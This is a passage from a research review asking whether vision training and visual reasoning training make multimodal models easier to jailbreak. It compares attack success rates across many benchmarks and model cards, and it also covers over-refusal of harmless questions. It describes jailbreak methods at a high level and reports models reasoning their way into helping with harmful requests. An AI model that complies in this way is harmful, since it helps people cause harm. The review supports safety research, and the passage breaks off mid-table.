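Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, blamed visual instruction tuning for making models easier to jailbreak. This training teaches a language model to follow instructions about images. They compared three VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5, with the language models those VLMs were built from. They asked each model 40 harmful questions, both on their own and inside four known text jailbreaks. The VLMs also received a picture, either related to the question or plain white. The researchers labelled all 1,800 replies by hand.

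All three VLMs gave harmful replies more often than their underlying language models. The difference between LLaVA-1.5 and its language model, Vicuna, was 27.5 points with the text jailbreaks and 6 without them (the paper writes both as percentages, but they are apparently percentage points). Pantazopoulos and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that the models had forgotten how to respond to harmful requests while learning to handle images. Their experiment could not confirm this hypothesis, because the VLMs always received an image and the language models never did.

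Later results suggest that the white picture was a poor stand-in for no picture. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang and colleagues attached a blank canvas to harmful requests typed in full. ASR rose from 48% to 81% on the open model Pixtral-12B, and by 39 points on another open model, apparently a smaller LLaVA-1.5. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested with a different set of requests, a blank canvas lowered ASR from 18% to zero. The white picture itself could therefore have caused some of LLaVA's extra harmful replies in 2024.

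Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, argued that the cause was the image input rather than forgetting. For three VLMs from the LLaVA family, they recorded last-layer activations for safe and unsafe instructions under three conditions: the original language model with text, the VLM with text alone, and the VLM with text and an image. In a two-dimensional plot, activations for safe and unsafe instructions were clearly separated in the language model and mostly separated in the VLM with text alone, but they overlapped when an image was present. Guo and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had left the safety training largely intact.

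The plot is not enough to support that conclusion. Like a probe, it cannot show whether the model refuses, and the experiment did not count refusals. Some of the mixing may also come from the averaging. For text alone, the researchers averaged the activations over the words, but with an image they averaged over the words and the image tokens together. Many images in their dataset were paired with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. If the image comes before the instruction, as it usually does in LLaVA models, its activations are the same in both cases. Including them in the average pulls the two groups together even if the model can still tell the instructions apart.

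Counting refusals under the same three conditions would settle most of the dispute. The change in refusals from the language model to the VLM with text alone would measure forgetting. The change when an image is added to the same requests would measure the effect of visual input.

### Refusals that vision training wears away

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, turned Llama 2 Chat 7B into a vision-language model using LLaVA's training data, after filtering out unsafe text and images. On two sets of text-only requests, the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. It rose about 20 points on SorryBench and 47 on the other set, which consists of text jailbreaks. These tests included no images, so at least in this model, vision training made it refuse less often, even though the data was harmless.

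Some of those refusals were unnecessary. Llama 2 Chat refused 68.0% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, while the VLM refused 19.6%. The training seems to have made the model more willing to answer harmful and harmless questions alike.

In the *MMAligner* tests, adding an image lowered refusals on all six VLMs. Forgetting and visual input can therefore both weaken refusals, so the two sides in 2024 were probably each describing part of the problem.

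In a comparison that bears more directly on the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues trained a second VLM from the same language model with the same visual instructions, but mixed in examples of safe replies to harmful images. The first model averaged 64.3 out of 100 on tests of image understanding and the second 64.1, but their ASRs on image jailbreaks were 96.2% and 3.1%. A model can evidently keep this level of image understanding and still refuse nearly all of these attacks.

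The added safety training was narrow, though. ASR on text-only requests was still 44.8%, so refusals learnt from images did not carry over well to text. The second VLM also gave harmful replies to 39.5% of the inputs in SIUO, a test in which recognising the danger requires combining the image and text. The 3.1% mostly reflects MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, whose attacks are easier to recognise.

### Visual reasoning models

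Developers usually make a visual reasoning model by taking a finished VLM and training it on worked solutions to problems about pictures, or by using reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers. This training mainly targets reasoning, one of the three parts of image understanding. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang et al., 2025) compared five such models with the four VLMs they were built from and reported a "reasoning tax", a loss of safety that accompanies the gain in reasoning.

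The reasoning models had an average ASR of 59.52%, compared with 28.22% for the base models. The paper reports this as a 31.30% increase, but it is an increase of 31.30 percentage points, and ASR more than doubled. The abstract gives a rise of 37.44%, which matches neither the point difference nor the relative increase. Some of the rise came from harmful text in the reasoning steps. Counting only the final answers, the reported rise was 25.89%, apparently also in percentage points. Two of the five models did not reliably separate reasoning from answer, so that figure either omits them or uses their whole replies.

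ASR rose most for the two models built on Qwen2.5-VL, by 40.06 points. Fang and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be poorly suited to combining reasoning with safety, but with only two models from that family, the training recipes could equally be responsible. Mulberry-Llama was the exception, as its ASR was 4.8 points lower than that of its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision.

The paper also scores the harm in each reply from 0 to 5, separately for typed requests and image jailbreaks. Averaging its published scores over ten categories of harm and two benchmarks gives the following.

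| Reasoning model | Base model | Harm, typed requests | Harm, image jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka-Qwen | Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5 → 3.0 | 3.6 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL | 1.3 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | LLaVA with Llama 3 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 3.9 → 3.8 |
| Mulberry-Llama | Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.4 → 2.1 | 3.1 → 3.8 |

For four of the five models, harm rose far more on text-only requests than on image jailbreaks. The base models already scored badly on image jailbreaks, which left less room for a rise there, but neither that nor better image understanding can explain why the models refused so many fewer text-only requests after training. The headline ASRs also seem to be for text-only requests, since the paper reports them alongside an average harm score of 1.43 for the base models, far below any base model's score on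 image jailbreaks.

The exception, Mulberry-Llama, also looks different in the table. It became safer on typed requests but less safe on image jailbreaks, which is the pattern the hypothesis predicts.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) shows that reasoning training can weaken refusals even when no images are involved. Three text models were trained on the same mathematics questions and answers, either with or without written reasoning. The attack success rate (ASR) rose much more when the reasoning was included. After training with reasoning, 67.3% of replies to harmful requests contained passages in which the model reasoned its way to helping, compared with 31.0% after training on the answers alone and 6.3% before either kind of training. The models seem to have learnt to keep working towards an answer, even on requests they should have refused. All three were base models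 without full safety training, so the effect on a finished assistant could differ.

### Jailbreak tests and safety-awareness tests

*Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven visual reasoning models and their base models on three jailbreak benchmarks. The attack success rate was on average 11.53 percentage points higher for the reasoning models than for their base models. The paper gives this figure as a percentage, but it is the mean of the 21 differences in the results table, which are in percentage points.

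The rises varied widely between models. Three of the models were built from Llama 3.2 Vision, and they rose by an average of 9 points for LlamaV-o1, 15 for Mulberry-Llama and 30 for LLaVA-CoT. All three learnt to write out reasoning about pictures, so the differences must come from how they were taught or how much their abilities improved. The smallest changes were in LMM-R1, which rose by about 4 points, and MM-Eureka, which fell slightly. Both models' developers relied on reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. This method might weaken refusals less than training a model to imitate written solutions, but two models are too few to establish that, and the version of MM-Eureka that Fang and colleagues tested stopped refusing many typed requests.

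Lou and colleagues also used SIUO and a second test of safety awareness, MSSBench. The average score fell by only 2.5 points on SIUO and was almost unchanged on MSSBench. Kimi-VL-Thinking improved by 10.9 points on SIUO, while R1-Onevision and LLaVA-CoT fell by 12.6 and 10.2. (The paper also lists MM-Eureka among the models that improved, but its table shows no gain on either test.)

The results for Kimi-VL-Thinking don't fully fit either view. Its higher SIUO score suggests that reasoning helped it detect dangers in ordinary-looking requests that its base model missed, as the rival view predicts. But its ASR on the jailbreak benchmarks, which use deliberate attacks, rose by an average of 10.6 points.

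Matched pairs matter here because a comparison of unmatched models gives the opposite result. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing model safety, reports an average safety rate of 56.3% for reasoning models on tests that combine images and text, compared with 53.8% for other models. Those averages cover models from different developers, whose safety training may differ more than their reasoning does.

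### Replacing the picture with a caption

Lou and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a written caption in place of each image. A larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the captions, so both models in a pair received the same description and their own ability to interpret images no longer mattered. The researchers used the results to examine whether images make each model less safe. The same results can also show whether the safety gap between a reasoning model and its base model depends on image input.

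The table shows the reasoning model's attack success rate (ASR) minus its base model's, in percentage points. In MM-SafetyBench, the images contain part of the harmful request. JailBreaKV mostly pairs text jailbreaks with assorted images.

| Base model → reasoning model | MM-SafetyBench, image | MM-SafetyBench, caption | JailBreaKV, image | JailBreaKV, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B → R1-Onevision | +13.1 | +16.8 | +19.6 | +16.4 |
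| Kimi-VL → Kimi-VL-Thinking | +13.8 | −1.9 | +11.4 | +10.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision → LLaVA-CoT | +33.8 | +1.5 | +27.9 | −3.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B → MM-Eureka | +0.5 | +1.7 | −3.2 | +1.1 |

R1-Onevision was less safe than its base model by about the same margin with captions as with images. The drop in safety therefore did not depend on better image understanding, which agrees with the large rise that Fang and colleagues found on typed requests.

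The gap between LLaVA-CoT and its base model, Llama 3.2 Vision, almost disappeared with captions instead of images, but mainly because the base model became much easier to jailbreak. Its ASR on JailBreaKV was 5.7% with images and 44.3% with captions, so it seems to have been more likely to refuse when given any image. Ren and colleagues had similarly found that it refused even to read out harmless words in a picture. Reasoning training may have removed this tendency, which would also explain why Mulberry-Llama became less safe with images and safer without them. From the image results alone, one could easily mistake this change for an effect of better vision.

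In this table, Kimi-VL's results on MM-SafetyBench best support the hypothesis. The reasoning model's ASR was 13.8 points higher with images and slightly lower with captions, which is consistent with it understanding the images better and being easier to jailbreak as a result. But training could also have weakened refusals specifically for inputs with images, and nobody measured how well the two models understood the images in this benchmark. Captions are also an imperfect substitute for images because they may state a danger that the image only implies, or omit it.

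A visual reasoning model may not see better than its base model. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that as a VLM's reasoning gets longer, the model relies more on what it has already written and less on the image. Showing it the image again at intervals partly reversed the resulting loss of accuracy. A model can therefore score higher on visual mathematics because it calculates better, while its reading and recognition stay the same or get worse.

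### Steering the first few reasoning steps

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also compares models before and after reasoning training. On Hades, a benchmark of image jailbreaks, the attack success rate (ASR) was 19.13% for Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% for R1-Onevision. The paper then reports restoring the models' refusals with almost no loss of reasoning ability. If reasoning ability itself made the models unsafe, restoring refusals should have reduced it.

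Their method doesn't change the VLM's weights. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step as the VLM writes it. If a step scores below a threshold, the system rejects it, inserts a few words reminding the VLM to think safely, and has it continue from there. Across five visual reasoning models, this lowered average ASR from 44.01% to 5.30%, while accuracy on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, went from 63.51% to 63.46%. Correcting the first one to three steps was usually enough, because reasoning that had turned towards refusal tended to continue that way.

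The reminder had to mention safety, as neutral phrases telling the model to think again did not work. Sampling up to 20 alternatives for the next step and picking the safest also failed. Ghosal and colleagues infer that the models can still produce safe reasoning but almost never do unprompted when under attack. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey of mostly text-based work, cites similar findings that reasoning models retain enough knowledge about safety but fail to use it while reasoning.

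Two ways of suppressing the reasoning helped much less, lowering average ASR only to about 31% and reducing accuracy by 9 to 11 points. Much of the weakness remained when the models wrote little or no reasoning, which suggests that the training changed how they respond to harmful requests, beyond giving them more room to reason their way into complying. The drop to 31% may overstate the improvement, because a harmful passage in the reasoning counted as a successful attack whether or not the answer was harmful, and shorter reasoning contains fewer such passages.

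These results are good evidence that a model can keep its visual reasoning ability and still refuse, but weaker evidence about why it stopped refusing, since a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Some of the improvement also comes from the outside safety model, which detected the harm for the VLM. With steering, R1-Onevision's attack success rate on Hades is 5.65%, lower than the base model's 19.13%, but the base model had no such help. MathVista contains no sensitive questions, so its scores cannot show whether steering causes over-refusal.

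Other evidence counts against blaming reasoning itself. *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for VLMs to reason with images. ASR was lowest when the models called external tools to work on the image, with an average relative drop of about 30%. More visual work went with fewer jailbreaks here, but the paper attributes the drop to a shift in the model's activations when it calls a tool, not to better image understanding.

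### Giving both models the same safety data

A fairer comparison would give a reasoning model and its base model the same safety training and test which is easier to jailbreak. If the two were then equally easy to jailbreak, the original difference probably arose because reasoning training weakened the model's refusals. If the reasoning model were still easier to jailbreak, its reasoning ability would be a more likely cause.

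*ProGuard* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VLAA-Thinker, a reasoning model derived from it, on the same safety data. The data taught both models to classify content as safe or unsafe, and neither was clearly better at this across five tasks. But a model can be good at labelling harmful requests and still comply with them, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks.

In text models, a small amount of safety data seems to reverse much of the loss of refusals caused by reasoning training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that became less likely to refuse harmful requests after harmless reasoning training, then largely recovered after training on a few examples of reasoning about safety. The retrained models also resisted simple jailbreaks to some extent, but did less well against a large and varied collection of them. The experiment did not give the original models the same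 safety training, so it shows that refusals can be recovered, but not whether a reasoning model ends up as safe as a model given only the safety training.

To isolate understanding, researchers would have to improve one copy of a model's vision and give another copy the same training in every other respect. One way to do it would be:

1. Train two copies of one VLM on the same pictures, questions and answers. For the second copy, add written descriptions that make it unnecessary to look at the pictures. Give the first copy irrelevant text of the same length.
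2. Mix the same safety examples into both sets of training data.
3. Check on harmless images that the first copy now understands more, and on typed harmful requests that the two refuse equally often.
4. Test both on harmful images matched in difficulty to the harmless ones, and on harmless images that look suspicious, to detect over-refusal.

If the first copy had a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful images, better image understanding would be the most likely cause. Under the rival view, its ASR would be equal or lower. Repeating the experiment with different amounts of safety data would show how much is needed to offset any rise.

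A version that needs less compute would freeze the language model and train only the image encoder and the connecting layer. The model's replies to text-only requests could not change, which would rule out the most obvious form of forgetting. The modality gap could still be a confound, because the new connecting layer might narrow or widen it, and the gap affected safety in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The researchers would therefore need to measure the gap in both copies.

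## Comparisons between weaker and stronger models

Few researchers can train two copies of a VLM, but many can send the same harmful images to a dozen finished models and rank the models by attack success rate (ASR). Such a ranking is direct evidence on the practical question of whether stronger models are easier to jailbreak than weaker ones, but much poorer evidence on whether better image understanding is the cause.

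### What a ranking mixes together

Models from different companies differ in size, training data and safety training. Commercial models often also run behind external filters, which can block a request before it reaches the model or a reply before it reaches the user. All of these can change the attack success rate (ASR), and safety work tends to improve along with vision.

This can hide a real effect of understanding or even make it look reversed. Suppose one company's two models understand 60% and 80% of a set of harmful images and comply with half of the ones they understand, so their ASRs are 30% and 40%. A second company's two models understand 85% and 95% and comply with a tenth of the ones they understand, so their ASRs are 8.5% and 9.5%. Better understanding raises ASR at both companies, yet the two models that understand the most have the lowest ASRs of the four.

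*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) compared four models on requests with images and requests with text alone, using the odds of a successful attack (successes divided by failures). With images, the odds were 1.7 times as high on GPT-5 as on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.4 times as high on Qwen Omni and 10.1 times as high on Pixtral Large. With text alone, the figures were 1.2, 6.3 and 13.2, respectively. The models ranked in the same order even when vision played no part, so most of the image ranking probably reflects how readily each model complies with harmful requests in general.

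Even that order depends on the test, since GPT-5 was harder to jailbreak than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *MMJailBench*. Wang and colleagues also measured how much each part of a test affected each model. Changing the harmful aim of the request changed ASR by 55 to 95 points on 15 of the 16 models. Moving the instruction from typed text into the image changed it by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 but by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A different mix of requests could therefore change the models' order.

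*Reading Scene States* (Wu, Cheng et al., 2026) found no simple relation between capability and vulnerability to jailbreaks among eight recent models. Its benchmark, SceneSafetyBench, pairs 75 images from the web with questions about the situation in each. The questions don't ask for harmful help outright, so a model has to recognise the activity in the image and reason about it before it can give such help. Each image appears in its original form and in four redrawn styles, such as pencil sketch and pixel art, which makes 375 image-question pairs.

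GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 to 10 for harmfulness, and from 1 to 5 each for detail and fit with the harmful aim. A reply counted as a successful attack if it scored at least 3 on all three.

| Model | ASR | Average harmfulness (1–10) | Average detail (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 72.3% | 5.30 | 4.27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.7% | 5.27 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7% | 6.10 | 3.81 |
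| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 64.0% | 5.43 | 4.03 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.9% | 5.13 | 3.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 5.29 | 3.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 45.6% | 4.42 | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 4.17 | 3.33 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had a higher attack success rate than three of the five small open models, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tied with Qwen3-VL-8B, the safest of the five. None of the three commercial models is its developer's flagship, so the comparison doesn't include the most capable models.

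Differences in scene recognition probably don't explain the differences between these models. A model that barely recognised the photographs should have had more trouble with pixel art, but average ASR varied only from 57.0% to 61.7% across the five styles. Some of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance. If the five versions of an image tend to produce the same result, each ASR is effectively based on 75 scenes and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Wu and colleagues also counted a request as a failed attack if the provider blocked it, so external filters may have lowered the commercial models' ASRs.

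### Where poor understanding protects a weak model

*The Side Effects of Being Smart* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) argues that models with stronger reasoning across several images can be easier to jailbreak. Its benchmark, MIR-SafetyBench, has 2,676 tests with two to four images each, and the harmful aim becomes clear only when a model works out how the images and the question relate. Across 19 models, the attack success rate ranged from 15.3% on GPT-5.1 to 87.6% on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a visual reasoning model.

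Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the harmless replies by type. One type was misunderstanding, in which the tested model missed the harmful aim and gave an irrelevant answer. The published shares are enough to calculate a conditional ASR for each tested model.

| Model | ASR | Misunderstandings, as share of harmless replies | Conditional ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5% | 46.5% | 61.9% |
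| Kimi-VL | 74.7% | 21.3% | 79.0% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 78.2% | 10.1% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.4% | 12.9% | 83.4% |
| Skywork-R1V3-38B | 85.3% | 6.4% | 86.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 1.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.2% | 3.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 0.6% | 15.3% |

LLaVA-1.5, an early model designed for single images, looks much safer on plain ASR than on conditional ASR, which excludes tests the model misunderstood. Kimi-VL-Thinking's ASR is 3.5 points higher than ordinary Kimi-VL's, but its conditional ASR is only 1.0 point higher. Most of the difference therefore comes from Kimi-VL-Thinking understanding more of the tests, as the causal reading predicts. Misunderstanding explains only about a third of the gap between InternVL3-38B and Skywork, the reasoning model that Chen and colleagues compare it with.

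The true effect of misunderstanding may be larger. Among the open models, about half to nine tenths of the harmless replies were vague or general answers about the harmful topic. Chen and colleagues interpreted these as evasion by models that understood the request, but a model that only partly understood it might answer the same way.

The pattern reverses for the strongest models. GPT-5.1 hardly ever misunderstood, and it refused and correctly named the harm on about 74% of all tests. No open model did so on more than about 3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability raises ASR when a task is near the limit of what a model can do, and that frontier models' safeguards keep working because the tasks are easy enough for them. More safety training would explain frontier models' low ASR equally well.

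The way the benchmark was built also favours a rise followed by a fall in ASR as models get stronger. Chen and colleagues tried each test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and revised it, for up to five rounds, until that model gave a harmful answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B should therefore have an ASR close to 100% on the finished set, and models similar to it in ability and training should have the next-highest ASRs. Weaker models may be unable to follow the tests, which would lower their ASR, and stronger models with different safety training can hardly have a higher ASR than Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

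Results for each test type are also inconclusive. Chen and colleagues report that tests demanding more abstract reasoning tend to have higher ASRs. Analogies were the most successful of the nine types against GLM-4.1V-Thinking, with an ASR of 93.4%, but the least successful against GPT-5.1 (5.0%) and all three Gemini models.

Misreading can also make a successful attack less harmful. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this with image editors in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*. Image editors return an altered picture rather than text, so they fall outside the usual definition of a VLM, but some use a VLM to interpret instructions. Hou and colleagues gave seven editors 1,054 images in which marks and writing conveyed the harmful instruction, with no typed text. ASR was 70.3% on GPT Image 1.5, 80.9% on Nano Banana Pro, 94.1% on Seedream 4.5 and 97.5% on the online version of Qwen-Image-Edit.

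Hou and colleagues also compared typed and visual instructions on about a fifth of the set. Visual instructions raised the share of valid, highly harmful edits from 44.9% to 71.2% on Nano Banana Pro and from 42.0% to 54.1% on GPT Image 1.5. The share fell slightly on Seedream and Qwen-Image-Edit, which sometimes misread the visual instructions and made invalid or trivial edits.

The examples show that misreading an image can weaken an attack, which supports the claim that image understanding is necessary. The figures add little further support, because the drops of 1.4 and 0.5 points amount to about three images and one image, respectively. Seedream and Qwen-Image-Edit also complied with around nine in ten of the typed instructions, so their attack success rates had little room to rise.

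### Sizes within one family

Models of different sizes from one family usually share a developer, much of their training data and similar safety training, so comparing them is fairer than comparing rival models. MIR-SafetyBench includes three such families, counting GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o as one.

| Model | ASR | Misunderstandings, as share of harmless replies | Unexplained refusals, as share of harmless replies |
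|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 74.2% | 23.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.6% | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.8% | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| InternVL3-38B | 81.4% | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.3% | 6.4% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 2.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 5.0% | 30.0% |

The Qwen pair fits the hypothesis best. The larger model misunderstood much less often and had a higher ASR, although removing the misunderstandings narrows the ASR gap only from 11.4 points to 7.4. Both models also belong to the same family as the model Chen and colleagues used to build the tests.

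InternVL3's attack success rate (ASR) rose between the 8B and 38B models and then fell at 78B, even though the largest model misunderstood the least. Short refusals without a reason rose from 1.9% of all replies at 38B to 8.7% at 78B, which accounts for nearly all of the drop. GPT-4o had a higher ASR than GPT-4o-mini, as the hypothesis predicts, but this was because GPT-4o-mini gave many more of these short refusals, not because it failed to understand.

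Larger models were safer in some tests. In Song and colleagues' tests of coarse text images, Qwen3-VL-32B had a higher peak ASR than the much larger 235B model. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages, reports that safety in the Qwen series generally improved with scale, and improved more in languages with plentiful training data. When the image carried most of the harm, however, models were more vulnerable in those languages than in others. Better comprehension of those languages might explain this, and would fit the hypothesis, but the languages also differ in how much safety training covered them.

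Model size is only a rough measure of image understanding. Much of a larger model's extra size is usually in the language model, while the image encoder may be the same. The larger model may recall more facts and reason better without being any better at reading or recognising images, and its safety training may also have been more effective.

Comparing two generations of a model at the same size avoids some of this. In the meme benchmark by Lee and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 and one version of LLaVA-1.6 both have 7 billion parameters and use Vicuna as their language model. The newer model completed 75% of the harmless tasks, up from 57%. It gave harmful replies to 66% of the harmful instructions, down from 75%, and completed 46% of the harmful tasks, about the same as before. The newer model was therefore clearly more capable but no more harmful. But every harmful instruction in this benchmark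 was typed, so a model could often follow it without understanding the meme.

The language model also affected how many harmful tasks LLaVA-1.6 completed. The version with Mistral completed 60%, 14 points more than the version with Vicuna, though their shares of harmful replies were similar, at 68% and 66%.

### Newer models from the same developer

In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI conclude that safety does not scale predictably with capability, and that some newer models are more vulnerable than their predecessors. Their 1,900 prompts seem to be 190 harmful requests, each in ten forms (one typed text, three image and six audio).

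For requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, image attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time on the Llama 4 models but at most 24% of the time on GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V. On a more general set of harmful requests, the highest success rate on Llama 4 was 40.8%. These four capable models evidently differ widely in safety, which supports the first conclusion, though Kumar and colleagues note that the lower rates might partly reflect overly cautious models.

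The claim about predecessors has much less evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested only those four models on images, and none of them is an earlier Llama. Their other example of a newer, more vulnerable model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they tested only on audio, alongside Gemini 2.5 Flash from the same generation. GPT-4o, which is older than Llama 4, resisted the image attacks better, but so did GLM-4.5V, which is newer than Llama 4.

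Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) compares the company's successive models more directly. In automated tests with image inputs, the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the company's safety policies more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash, by 9.6 points, and the general release did so by 12.9 points. (The card calls these absolute percentage changes, which apparently means percentage points.) Across the same three versions, scores rose from 56.4% to 62.0% and then 65.4% on Vibe-Eval, a test of image understanding, and from 71.7% to 76.7% and then 79.7% on MMMU, a test of visual reasoning. Image understanding and policy violations therefore rose together at each step, as the causal reading predicts.

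But violations on typed requests also rose, by 4.1 points in the preview and 8.7 in the general release, and better vision cannot explain that. Google attributes the rise to training Gemini 2.5 to follow instructions more closely, which made it more willing to engage with requests that older models had wrongly refused. Google also reviewed flagged replies by hand and describes them as overwhelmingly false alarms or mild cases, mostly in response to explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material in creative work. Evaluators outside the development team found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

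Greater willingness to follow instructions could explain the rise on both kinds of input, but it would not by itself explain why the rise was larger with images, by 5.5 points in the preview and 4.2 in the general release. That difference could be due to better vision, refusals that weakened more for images than for text, or an automated judge that makes more mistakes when an image is involved.

Image violations fell in three later comparisons from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Card* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

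| New model | Compared with | Change in violations, typed requests | Change in violations, image inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | +9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general release | Gemini 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −21.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 |

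The most informative change is in Flash-Lite, where violations with images fell by 21.7 points while those on typed requests hardly changed, so Google seems to have changed something specific to images. If the newer model also understands images better, as newer versions usually do, that improvement did not prevent a large gain in safety. Among later model cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports better overall safety than Gemini 3 Flash, while *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* report little change from the versions before them.

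Outside tests also suggest that Google's newer and larger models are harder to jailbreak. On MIR-SafetyBench, the attack success rate was 64.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 50.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the older Sonnet 3.7 on visually exclusive attacks.

### What Google's automated tests leave out

Google says these figures come from automated tests, not from human evaluation or the red teaming it also carries out, in which specialists look for ways around a model's safeguards. An automated test that sends prepared prompts can miss a weakness that a person would find by changing the attack after each refusal.

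The tests also measure more than jailbreaks. Google's policies cover harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus, as well as dangerous instructions. Their combined total can rise because a model writes more suggestive fiction, even if it is no more willing to explain how to build a weapon.

The Gemini 2.5 Flash card gives changes in violation rates but not the rates themselves, so a rise of 12.9 points could be from 2% to 14.9% or from 40% to 52.9%. The card also doesn't include the number of images each model misread, so readers can't tell how much of the increase came from better image understanding. Google revises its tests and warns against comparing results between cards, so the changes in the table can't be combined to show a trend.

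Reviewing only the flagged replies by hand can reveal harmless replies that the automated judge marked as violations, but not harmful replies that it failed to flag.

### How harmful the successful attacks are

Chen and colleagues compare three models' answers to one request to illustrate how jailbreaks of stronger models could do more harm. The weakest model gives a generic reply, the middle one a flawed and incomplete procedure, and the strongest a detailed and dangerous one. A single request can't show how common this pattern is.

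SceneSafetyBench offers broader but mixed evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average harmfulness score, at 6.10 out of 10, although two small open models had higher attack success rates. The five open models averaged 4.0 out of 5 for detail, compared with 3.5 for the three commercial models.

Those averages cover both successful and unsuccessful replies, so they combine how often a model helps and how harmful its help is. They also leave out requests that a provider blocked, which could make a commercial model look worse. A detailed answer may also be wrong, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have missed technical errors because it is older and probably less capable than several of the models it scored.

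Hou and colleagues come closer to separating frequency from severity by counting the edits that were both valid and highly harmful. Nano Banana Pro and the open editor BAGEL each produced such edits on 70.6% of inputs. Nano Banana Pro refused or blocked about a fifth of the inputs, while BAGEL ran without safeguards and had an ASR of 100%. But 87% of the edits that got through on Nano Banana Pro were valid and highly harmful, compared with 71% on BAGEL, and this greater severity fully offset the lower ASR.

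That trade-off does not hold across all seven editors. On GPT Image 1.5, 74% of successful attacks produced valid, highly harmful edits. The share was 90% on Qwen-Image-Edit when Hou and colleagues ran it themselves without safeguards, and 76% on its online version. The way a company deploys a model may therefore affect severity as much as the model's ability does.

Measuring severity also requires a judge with good vision. Gemini 3 Pro rated 75.0% of a sample of edits as valid and highly harmful, compared with 75.1% for human raters. The small model Qwen3-VL-2B rated only 27.8% that way, apparently because it often overlooked subtle changes. Even a judge that notices every change rates only how harmful a result looks. To learn whether stronger models give more useful help with harmful requests, specialists would have to compare the accuracy of weaker and stronger models' successful replies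 to the same requests.

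## Whether better image understanding can also prevent jailbreaks, and what defences cost

The opposing view is that a model that understands more of a harmful picture will also refuse more often. Rankings of finished models can't isolate that effect. Better tests are tasks where the danger is clear only from the image, and defences that make a model use the image's content before it answers.

### Danger that only the picture reveals

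*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MSSBench, a benchmark of 1,960 query-image pairs in which the safety of the query depends on the image. For example, a question about how to practise running is harmless if the image shows a clear path but dangerous if it shows the edge of a cliff. The activity is safe in half the images and unsafe in the other half. In 1,200 pairs a user talks to a chat assistant, and in the other 760 someone gives a household robot an instruction.

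A model should help in the safe scenes, and warn or decline in the unsafe ones. The words alone give little away, so a model that ignores the image will average about 50%, whether it always helps or always refuses. These are the results for the chat assistant, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model | Correct in safe scenes | Correct in unsafe scenes | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
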